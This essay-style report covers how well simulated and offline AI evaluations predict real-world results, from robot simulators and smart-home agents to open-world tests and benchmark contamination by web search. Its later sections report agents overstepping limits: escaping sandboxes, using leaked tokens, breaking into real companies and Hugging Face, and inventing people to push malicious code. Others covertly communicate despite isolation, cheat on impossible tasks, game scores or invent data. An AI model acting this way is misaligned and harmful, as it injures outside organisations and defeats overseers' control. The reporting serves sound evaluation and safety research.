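To test the method, Jakobi used a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. It had to drive down a corridor, notice a light on one side, and turn towards that side when it reached a T-junction. His simulation, about 300 lines of code, modelled only a straight corridor. Instead of simulating the junction, the program turned the robot ninety degrees at the end of the first corridor and put it in the middle of a second one. This left a wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening, so Jakobi made the readings from that part of the wall random from trial to trial. He also varied the corridor's width between 13 and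 23 cm, its length between 40 and 60 cm, and the robot's starting angle.

Jakobi reports that programs that did reliably well in this crude simulation also worked very robustly in the real maze. He reports the same of the programs he evolved for a second robot, which had to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle.

Jakobi counted a robot as successful if it did the task in reality, whether or not it behaved as it had in the simulation. His method can therefore justify confidence in a pass even if the simulated score is inaccurate. Failures are much less informative, because too much random variation, he warns, will prevent any successful program from evolving, even for a task that is easy in reality.

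It also depends on the builder noticing what is artificial, which Jakobi describes as the hardest part. The testers who left an answer in a Cybench configuration file could have exposed the problem by removing the file in half of the trials, but they would have needed to know the answer was there, in which case they would have deleted it.

From 2017, researchers training neural networks for robots used a similar idea called domain randomisation. They trained a network in many versions of a simulation with different colours, lighting and camera positions, and often with different masses and friction, in the hope that the real world would look like one more version. This is unlikely to work if reality is too far outside the range of variation. For example, an agent trained only in simulated offices without an internet connection won't learn how to use the web, however much the offices vary.

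### Do simulators rank robots as physical trials do?

Randomisation makes a robot less sensitive to a simulator's errors but does not show how large they are. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured these errors by running the same robot control programs, known as policies, in a simulator and in physical trials.

Some simulators produce scores that closely match those from physical robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that is itself a neural network. Its developers ran eight policies in it, starting from the same views as in RoboArena, an evaluation on physical robots. The Pearson correlation between the simulated and real scores, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was 0.989. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the policies, was 0.970. Repeating the evaluation in the simulator took 100 hours of computing on a single data-centre chip.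 *WorldComposer* (2026), which covers four policies and three tasks, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91.

Simulated scores can correlate highly with real ones and still be badly wrong. If a simulator halved every policy's success rate, the correlation would still be 1. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on simulated surgical robots, therefore also uses the mean bias error, which is the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated and physical scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly higher.

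Correlations can also hide whether a ranking mistake matters. In this invented example, two simulators each put one pair of policies in the wrong order.

| Policy | Physical trials | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| C | 48% | 25% | 20% |

The Spearman correlation is 0.5 for both simulators. But Simulator 1 only reverses the order of two policies that are almost equally good, while Simulator 2 would lead someone to choose B, which succeeds 30 points less often than A. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains the mean maximum rank violation, a measure that distinguishes the two cases. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and record the largest difference in real success between it and any of them. They then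 average these differences over all the policies, which gives 1.3 points for Simulator 1 and 20 points for Simulator 2.

Simulator 1 also has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 despite getting the order wrong, which illustrates the warning in *SimFoundry* (2026) that this correlation doesn't directly measure whether a simulator preserves rankings. The simulator understates success by 24 points on average, so it would be very poor for predicting how often a robot will drop objects, though good for choosing a policy.

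Most of these comparisons are small. *H2RBench* (2026) computes its correlations from 16 pairs of methods and tasks. A correlation of 0.8 from 16 independent pairs would be compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.93, and pairs that share a method or a task aren't fully independent.

The physical results are uncertain too. *PolaRiS* (2025) treats the ranking from 20 physical runs per policy in each environment as the true one. If two policies have true success rates of 60% and 50%, the worse one will finish ahead in about one in five such comparisons, and a simulator that disagreed with the physical ranking might then be right.

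### SimVerity and the lights that were slow to go out

Rankings and averages don't show whether a system that passes a particular test in a simulator would also pass it in reality. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SimVerity* for AI agents that control smart homes. They ran matching scenarios in the simulator SimuHome and in a real home with off-the-shelf smart lights and sensors, and applied the same checks to both.

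A camera monitored the real lights. The researchers first checked that it could detect whether a light was on or off, and they discarded sessions in which it couldn't, for example because of fading light at dusk. They treated missing evidence as no result rather than as agreement.

The main measure is the false clearance risk, the share of simulator passes that fail in the real home. In 240 trials with a single light, every trial passed every check in the simulator, but not in the real home.

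| Check in the real home | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The command was complete at the first reading | 240 |
| The software reported the right state | 20 |
| The camera saw the right state | 42 |
| The light had settled in the right state | 0 |

The 42 failures the camera caught each lasted less than a second. They occurred only when the agent was turning a light off and the check came within a quarter of a second of the command. A check of the final state would have missed all of them.

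Whether the simulator is accurate enough therefore depends on the question. Someone who wants the lights off after leaving for work can trust it, at least in this home. There were no failures in 240 trials, so if the trials were independent, the true failure rate is probably below about 1.2%. The simulator is unreliable for an agent that turns off a light and acts on the result a tenth of a second later. In all five such trials in a pilot study, the camera still showed the light on. The timing of the check also matters within the simulator, where waiting three seconds raised one agent's success at changing the lights from 44% to 62%.

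Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict which passes would fail. They used 586 trials to estimate the failure rate for each combination of check, type of command and arrangement of devices. They applied these estimates, unchanged, to a new arrangement in which a sensor on a door controlled a lamp. The passes in this part came from the home's own software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. In 132 physical trials over eleven sessions, the camera showed 38 false passes. The predictions beat a simpler method that ignored the differences between the checks in all eleven sessions.

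That record is less impressive than it looks. Eight of the sessions took place on one day, and six of those eight produced identical results, so they are not eight independent confirmations. In seven of the eight, a plain table of how long each device had taken in the past predicted failures better than the researchers' method did. The researchers hypothesize that such a table works best when conditions stay the same and that their method may do better when conditions change.

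Checking one simulator against another can't replace physical trials if both leave out the same delay, because both will make the same mistake. Zhan and colleagues compared a second simulator, S5-HES, with stored results from 160 of the light trials. S5-HES couldn't assess the 40 trials with the shortest delay, because it runs in steps of a tenth of a second. On the other 120, its results matched SimuHome's every time, including on 21 passes that the camera had shown to be false. Requiring a pass from both simulators reduced the rate of false passes from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it excluded the 40 trials with the shortest delay.

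Most of these trials followed a fixed plan. When AI agents chose the commands themselves, one agent carried out the expected actions in all 32 trials, and the camera caught 12 false passes. Another agent did so in only 23 of 32 trials, too few for the researchers to accept its results. In simulation, they got an agent of the same design to match the expected actions 100% of the time by changing the model and the service that ran it. If an agent acts differently in the two settings, testers can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the simulator.

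The error also varied between sites. In 200 trials across an office and a second home, the researchers found no false passes on any check they could carry out. The software there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. But the cameras at those sites couldn't time events to within a second, so the researchers might have missed brief failures like the 42 in the first home.

### When nobody can run the real trial

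Measuring a simulation's error requires real trials. Zhan and colleagues used lights because a light that stays on a moment too long does no harm. They also worry about space heaters on smart plugs, and they acknowledge that nobody can practise leaving real burners on too long.

People often build simulations because real trials are dangerous, slow or expensive, so the simulations they need most are often the hardest to check. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which aims to replace physical robot trials, reports that its simulated scenes were very difficult to recreate in the real world. It compares the two on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but it is very little evidence for a simulator meant to cover many tasks. Nobody could responsibly run even one such comparison to check a simulation of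 an attack on a working hospital's network.

Harmless cases can be a guide to dangerous ones, and a few real results can correct many simulated ones, when the same mechanism produces the error in both cases. If a heater's plug and a lamp's plug use the same software and respond equally fast, the delay measured on the lamp is a good estimate for the heater. But this again relies on Pearl and Bareinboim's assumption, and the office and the second home show that even another set of lamps can behave differently. We may not know which mechanisms a simulation of a hospital network leaves out, and measuring its error on a harmless network won't reveal those that exist only in the hospital.

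## The view that ability should be tested in real settings

Some researchers would rather run the whole test in the real setting, since measuring a simulation's error takes real trials anyway. Kapoor and colleagues call their version an open-world evaluation. An agent gets one long, messy task, usually on live services, and people help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The researchers then read the logs of what it did. They want these tests to complement benchmarks.

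### Five dimensions

Open-world evaluations differ from benchmarks along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in steps that depend on one another |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
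| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Also to clear incidental obstacles |
| Method of evaluation | An average score | Close reading of logs |

No single dimension decides whether a test qualifies. Kapoor and colleagues include the C compiler that Claude agents wrote and a livestream in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a Pokémon game and got stuck in one place for about 80 hours, although both of these ran in sandboxes. Their usage is looser than the name suggests. Only openness concerns the real setting, and a sandboxed test could have the other four dimensions.

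Real use of an agent counts as a test of its ability only if somebody systematically and publicly documents what the agent did. When Anthropic used agents to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser, the main aim was to fix the flaws rather than to test the agents, so that work also counts only if it was documented in this way.

### An app for breathing exercises

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX, a project in which they aim to publish a new open-world evaluation every one or two months. In the first, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The app could be simple, because many benchmarks already test programming. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent could do the rest of the job, which includes obtaining signing certificates, putting a privacy policy on a public web page, filling in Apple's compliance forms and passing a review by Apple's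 staff.

The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers told it that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. The setup took them about eight hours of work and $50.

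In 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People intervened five times. Four of the interventions had causes outside the agent. OpenClaw crashed once, and the others were needed because Apple blocks automated clicks on sensitive login dialogs and because a person had to approve the release. The fifth was needed because the agent couldn't find the Apple credentials that the researchers had given it earlier. After a team member suggested reusing them, it searched its files, found a key that let it check the review without logging in, and carried on.

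Development and submission cost about $25. The other $975 or so went to checking every five minutes whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, delegated these checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

The agent also made an error that the researchers found only when they read the logs. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent entered one reserved for use in fiction instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that counting the agent's requests for help may have encouraged it to invent the number.

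### What a coding test would have missed

A sandboxed coding test would have ended once the app ran and passed its checks. The agent would probably have passed for less than $25 without making either of its errors visible, since such tests rarely require a phone number or make an agent keep track of credentials for ten days. The test also would not have shown that waiting could cost 39 times as much as the work itself. Somebody could build a mock App Store with the same form, but they would have to think to include the phone number.

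In one respect the real setting was the easier test. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing, which an ordinary automatic test could have caught, and the screenshot on its store page has obvious formatting errors. The maintainers who judged SWE-bench solutions, however, were stricter than the automatic grader, so judges in real settings can be either more lenient or stricter than automatic tests. Publication therefore shows that the agent can get a simple app through Apple's review, but not that it can make a good one. Because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, we also don't know how the agent would have handled a rejection.

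### Research questions with no published answer

The second CRUX experiment tested a much harder kind of work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, the open web, rented computing and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers.

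The researchers chose not to use the conference's real reviewers. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers at little cost and report only the acceptances. The original authors had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in detail.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty rented machines, though nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

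A lack of money probably doesn't explain these failures, since both agents spent less than half of their model budget. A bug in OpenClaw reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, yet the two papers had similar faults. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its Codex software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and also made no novel contribution.

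The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and the interpretation. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. The experiment supports the claim that these agents, with these resources, did not answer these two questions. The researchers plan to use newer models and more papers.

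### Looking for flaws that nobody planted

In most computer-security tests, the agent looks for flaws that the test's designers planted. Two British exercises instead tested for unknown flaws in systems that were in use or nearly in use.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, of a staging copy of its own research platform. The copy was a separate installation with the same defences but no real data. AI agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach things that a researcher shouldn't see. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. The institute's engineers thought that a routine review would probably have missed it. The finding applied equally to the working platform, so very little extrapolation is needed to conclude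 that the model could succeed in a real setting.

The institute also asked a coding agent to read the platform's source code. This method was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the reported problems were minor or impossible to exploit. Only experienced engineers could sort the reports, so the method ended up taking the most staff time. A score that counted only the flaws found would leave out this work.

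The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026) reports a larger trial, in which teams from nine government organisations spent a month scanning their public code with AI models. They made 407 findings, some critical. In one case, an outsider could have made a government project's automated build system run commands by putting them in a comment on a proposed code change. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

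The trial used £13,000 of model time, or about £32 for each of the 407 findings. That excludes the cost of having people check the results, and some of the findings were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had guarded against. Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed, so the trial can't give a success rate as a test on a mock network with a known number of planted flaws could.

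The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also concludes that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. The trial is weak evidence for this on its own, because the teams built different tools and scanned different code.

### How much one success shows

The App Store experiment shows that an agent can get an app published, but not how often it would. By the usual 95% standard, a single success rules out only success rates below 5%. To rule out rates below 90%, the researchers would need 29 successes in a row, which an agent with a 90% success rate would achieve about 4.7% of the time (0.9^29). At roughly $1,000 an attempt, this would cost about $29,000, and Apple's staff would have to review 29 unneeded apps.

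Selective reporting makes a lone success even less informative. If ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and the public may never hear about the failures. CRUX helps counter this by announcing its plans, and it has published a failure as well as a success.

An early warning, though, may only need to show that something is possible. Suppose a spammer finds a cheap way to wait for Apple's review, so that each attempt to publish an app costs $25, and the spammer's agent succeeds one time in ten. Each published app would then cost $250 on average, and Apple would have reason to prepare even though the agent usually fails.

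### Comparing agents while the world changes

Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations can't reliably rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. The internet also changes between runs. An agent that succeeds next year may be better than this year's, or it may have found a solution that someone has since posted online. Using unpublished research questions prevents the agent from looking up the answer, but the rest of the web still changes.

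These problems come from having few runs at different times, but some real settings allow many runs at once. *ATLAS* (2026) reports a live comparison at Meituan, a Chinese company that sells local services. For 14 days, the company ran an old and a new version of its agent side by side, with nearly two million users each. Users of the new version placed 6.13% more paid orders. Anything else that changed during those two weeks affected both groups. Few tasks are this suitable for a live comparison, because Meituan had a finished product and an outcome that a computer could count. We also can't tell from a rise in orders whether the agent gave good advice.

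Testers can also use real requests as a test. *K-Bench* (2026) describes two ways to do this. RealClawBench reconstructs 281 tasks from developers' sessions with agents and scores them automatically, so it must discard any task that can't be checked automatically. *K-Bench* uses scientists' requests and keeps their original mix, but relies entirely on judges for the scores.

### Who gets the credit, and what it costs

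When people help an agent, it can be hard to tell who deserves credit for its success. In an experiment led by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, which Kapoor and colleagues include in their survey, two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed when working alone, producing solutions that only gamed the score. One succeeded with human guidance, so a headline crediting the agent alone would have been misleading.

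The proposed remedy is to record when, why and how people step in. This still requires judgement, as Kapoor and colleagues admit about their decision to attribute the OpenClaw crash to infrastructure. Help also matters less when the agent fails. In the research experiment, people extended the deadline by a day and asked the agents to rewrite unreadable drafts. Critics could have pointed to this help if the papers had been accepted, but the authors rejected them despite it, which makes the failure more convincing.

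The ten earlier evaluations in the survey cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to how hard the task was. Expert time may be a tighter limit than money. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs of the second experiment, and even a careful reading can miss things. However, nobody had to build an artificial world. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a realistic sandbox that is hard to cheat takes so much engineering that the real setting can be cheaper. This is plausible for a handful of runs, but a sandbox is soon worth the work if testers reuse it thousands of times.

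### People who never agreed to take part

Tests on live services can impose on outsiders. Agents in the AI Village, a project where they pursue open-ended goals on their own computers, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In the App Store experiment, Apple's staff had to review an app created only for the test.

Kapoor and colleagues kept their two practice runs out of Apple's queue. They told Apple's security team about the result four weeks before publishing it, but the reviewers had already done the work by then. The team now recommends that a second agent watch the first and flag anything odd as it happens, which might have caught the invented phone number before it reached Apple. AISI owned its platform, so it could attack a staging copy and avoid disturbing its researchers, but the CRUX team could not copy Apple's review process.

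## How internet access changes what can be solved

Most benchmarks run on computers without an internet connection, while open-world evaluations usually run online. An internet connection gives an agent tools and documents, may give it the answers to the test, lets it reach live systems and people, and means the test can change from one month to the next. Cutting the connection removes all four effects, some of which raise the score while others lower it. The table compares an offline test with a real job that people do online.

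| What the connection supplies | Effect of cutting it |
|---|---|
| Tools and documents | The test is too hard |
| Published answers to the test questions | The test loses a shortcut that would have made it too easy |
| Live systems and people | Too hard if they would have helped the agent, too easy if they would have got in its way |
| Change over time | Too hard or too easy, depending on what has changed |

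### How much the agent loses offline

How much agents lose without search varies a lot between tasks. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three web-searching agents from Perplexity with search on and off. For one of them, Sonar Deep Research, search roughly tripled the score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in many fields, and more than doubled the score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Search made almost no difference to any of the agents' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

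These agents' offline scores therefore predicted their online scores well on GPQA but were far too low on HLE. Some of the gain from searching may be spurious, though, because the agents could find answers to the test questions as well as useful background.

### Answers that somebody has published

A benchmark question has a known answer, and copies of both often end up on the web. A doctor with a new patient can't look up that patient's diagnosis in a question bank, so an agent that finds a test answer there has used a shortcut that isn't available in the real job. If this shortcut is the only difference between an online test and the real job, the best result on the test is an upper bound on the best result on the job.

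The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards institute NIST, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no stated rule. Such solutions make the score less valid and comparisons unfair to models that use the intended method.

The Center illustrates the problem by reporting that performance fell by about 15% when Han and colleagues at Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, including many benchmarks. The Center omits that they found this drop only on questions for which the agents had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, which were about 3.4% of the questions on HLE. If the 15% means percentage points, this lowers the overall HLE score by about half a point (0.034 × 15 = 0.51).

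A half-point error can matter when leading models are nearly tied, but it is a much smaller problem than a 15-point error would be. The drop itself is fairly convincing because the researchers reran the same questions with the site blocked, so it can't be explained by those questions being easier than the rest.

Their method probably missed other leaks, however, because it looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. In another experiment, they let the agents see only pages from before each benchmark's release, and scores on HLE and SimpleQA were again lower than with unrestricted search. Later pages that copy or discuss the questions may have raised the unrestricted scores. But the date filter also removes harmless new pages, and it can miss undated ones.

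The 3.4% figure also doesn't apply to every agent. Han and colleagues tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI too, and these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Finding an answer is not the same as needing it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the content of the pages as well as their addresses. They used a language model to judge whether a page the agent opened contained the answer. In their main tests, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent answered six sets of medical questions.

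The worst leaks were on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its current choice was right 19% of the time at the step where it found an answer, and 79% of the time one step later.

Even so, these leaks explain only a small part of the benefit of searching. The agent scored 72.5% on MedMCQA with search off and 87.3% with search on. The published counts imply that, with search on, it scored about 85% on the questions whose answers it didn't find online. If those questions were about as hard as the others, finding answers accounts for two or three points of the almost 15-point gain. The share could be larger, because the detection method misses some leaks. On another of the six sets, the method caught 83% of the leaks that human reviewers had identified.

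Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. The agent found leaked answers to only three of these, and leaving those three out lowers its score from 24.8% to 23.3%. The 4% estimate appears to depend on counting every question for which the search results included a suspicious address, such as a dataset's page. That is much weaker evidence of cheating than finding the answer, and on two of the six question sets the agent did worse on such questions than on the rest.

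An agent can also find answers online to many questions that it could solve without them. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search on and 97% with search off, so these pages could hardly have raised its score by much.

Leakage also depends on where an agent searches. Valyu, an agent that seems to search specialist sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the answers to the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

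Estimates of how many exam answers are online depend on what counts as a match. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a 57-subject exam. The correct answer appeared in the search results for 25.3% of them, but a short answer can appear on a page unrelated to the question. The results contained both the answer and a good part of the question's wording for only 13.8% of the questions.

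Published answers can still be available to a model without internet access. According to NIST, agents working on SWE-bench Verified have found information about later versions of the code in the project's revision history, which was inside the test environment. The model may also have learned the answers in training.

### Why a search tool can lower a score

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions that are supposed to require persistent web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without any tools, still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Searching added 28.5 points, so the model could get more than half of its score without searching.

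The researchers then gave the models a search tool again, but it searched a fixed collection of documents instead of the web. They removed every document that supported the right answer and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. MiniMax M2.5 answered only 8.0% of the questions in four attempts. The average over six models was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools.

An agent can ignore a useless search tool and answer from memory, but the agents in these tests mostly seem to have used search to check their own guesses. More than half of their queries came from ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had read. If an agent finds no support for a correct guess and a misleading document seems to support a wrong one, the agent may switch to the wrong guess. In ordinary searches of the same collection, the agents also used the supporting evidence they retrieved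 less than a third of the time.

The drop may also come from a difference in instructions. The instructions for the test without tools told the models to make their best guess and not to overthink it, while the usual instructions for the search agents asked for a rigorous investigation that cross-checks several sources. A model that follows the search instructions should be reluctant to give an answer it can't support. Running both tests with the same instructions would separate this effect from the effect of bad search results.

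MiniMax M2.5's 8.0% result is useful mainly as evidence that a poor search tool can be worse than none. A tester who builds an imitation of the web but leaves out important pages could therefore make a test harder than it would be with no web at all. The result isn't an estimate of how well the model would do offline, where no search engine would return misleading documents, or on the open web, where the supporting pages still exist.

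A search can also mislead an agent even when it finds the answer. Wang and colleagues noticed that some websites list a multiple-choice question's options in a different order than the test does. The agent sometimes copied the right option's letter from the page, which made its answer wrong, and corrected itself a step or two later.

### Tests that change while nobody edits them

Researchers can avoid both memorised and published answers by writing questions about recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, the eleven agents scored from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp.

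The new questions were apparently no harder for people. A separate group of human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, and spent about the same time on each set. This supports the view that the agents' BrowseComp scores had depended partly on memory. But all the agents used the same search service, and the results might differ with one that covers recent pages better or worse.

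The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven but beat five of the others on the recent questions. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only eleven models, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Questions based on recent information can become easier over time. A model trained next year may have learned the facts, and someone may have put the questions and answers online by then. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents automatically replace old questions with new ones based on recent information. On its current set of 800 questions, even the best models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them. Replacing the questions keeps the test difficult to pass from memory, but scores from different years then come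 from different tests.

Even when the questions stay the same, results from agents that search the live web are hard to compare over time, because pages disappear and new ones give answers away. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of HLE to be removed from Hugging Face to protect the benchmark, and warned that this might make their results hard to reproduce. The alternative is a fixed collection of documents, so that every agent searches the same ones whenever it is tested. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) uses one called BrowseComp-Plus. Such a test can't measure how well an agent copes with changes to the web since the collection was made.

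### Tasks that a faulty set-up made unsolvable

A blocked connection can make a task impossible without the testers intending it. In May 2026, during training at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its environment had no internet access. OpenAI says in its technical report on a later incident that it had not meant to set an impossible task. After working on the task for a long time, the agent tried to get internet access by attacking the server that supplied its software packages, but failed.

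Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the same server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, a third agent had the same task with internet access, but it couldn't find the file through public searches. It then used somebody's exposed login token to look for the file on Hugging Face. Internet access alone had therefore not been enough to fix the task.

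Failures on tasks like these don't measure ability, but what the agents did next is evidence of how they behave when no permitted method works. NIST mentions an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested this deliberately by building impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable models generally cheated more often.

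### AISI's test with an open connection

Between April and July 2026, agents in computer-security tests took unauthorised actions against real organisations in several incidents. In one of them, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents from seven models attacked mock company networks. AISI wanted to find the upper limit of the models' abilities, so it gave them the resources of a capable human attacker. The agents could download tools from the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

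In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent seemed to believe, wrongly, that the project was connected to its task, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

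AISI identifies several causes. The task was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent also went out of scope in some runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions listed the networks to attack and some systems to leave alone, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet.

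Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two. The overall figure of 10 runs out of 122 is therefore not a general rate of agent misbehavior. Even the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because an early run on a live internet can change the test for later runs. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

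The incident also shows how live people can make a task easier or harder. The agent could try to deceive a maintainer, who would have been absent from an offline test, but the maintainer could also recognise the code as malicious and refuse it. With a simulated maintainer that accepted every change, the attack would have succeeded instead of failing.

### Irregular's tests, which were online by mistake

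In tests run by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, agents had internet access because of a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between Irregular and its client Anthropic. The tests were meant to be offline, and the agents' instructions stated that they had no internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic began after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

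In four of the six, Irregular had by chance given its fictional target the name of a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet, and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, an internal research model couldn't reach its simulated target and scanned about 9,000 others before it broke into a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that this target was real. (Whether the models believed that they were in a simulation is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

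An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in one of Irregular's tests. It broke into a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target. OpenAI attributes the break-in to the same kind of misconfiguration.

The six runs are about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 in which Claude could conceivably have obtained internet access. In many of those runs, it may have had no working connection or no reason to look for one, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them. To estimate that rate, a tester would have to count only the runs that had an open connection. Anthropic also warns against using these incidents to compare its three models, because each faced a different scenario.

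These runs are also poor evidence about the skill Irregular meant to test. Claude used only basic methods against the real organisations and found no complex flaws. The simulated target may have been much harder or easier to break into than the real company Claude attacked instead. A tester who saw only that the agent had obtained some credentials would not know whether they came from the simulated target or the real company.

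### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI deliberately isolated agents from the internet during its own security tests, including ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, agents taking these tests reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. Several inferred that Hugging Face might hold materials or solutions for their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of Hugging Face's working systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

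Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The internal model did most of the work. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The finding comes from an independent investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. They did not cover the impossible tasks in May, so OpenAI's account is our only source for those.

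Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July (Willison, 2026). OpenAI says it had informed Hugging Face on 20 July, after linking the attack to its own tests.

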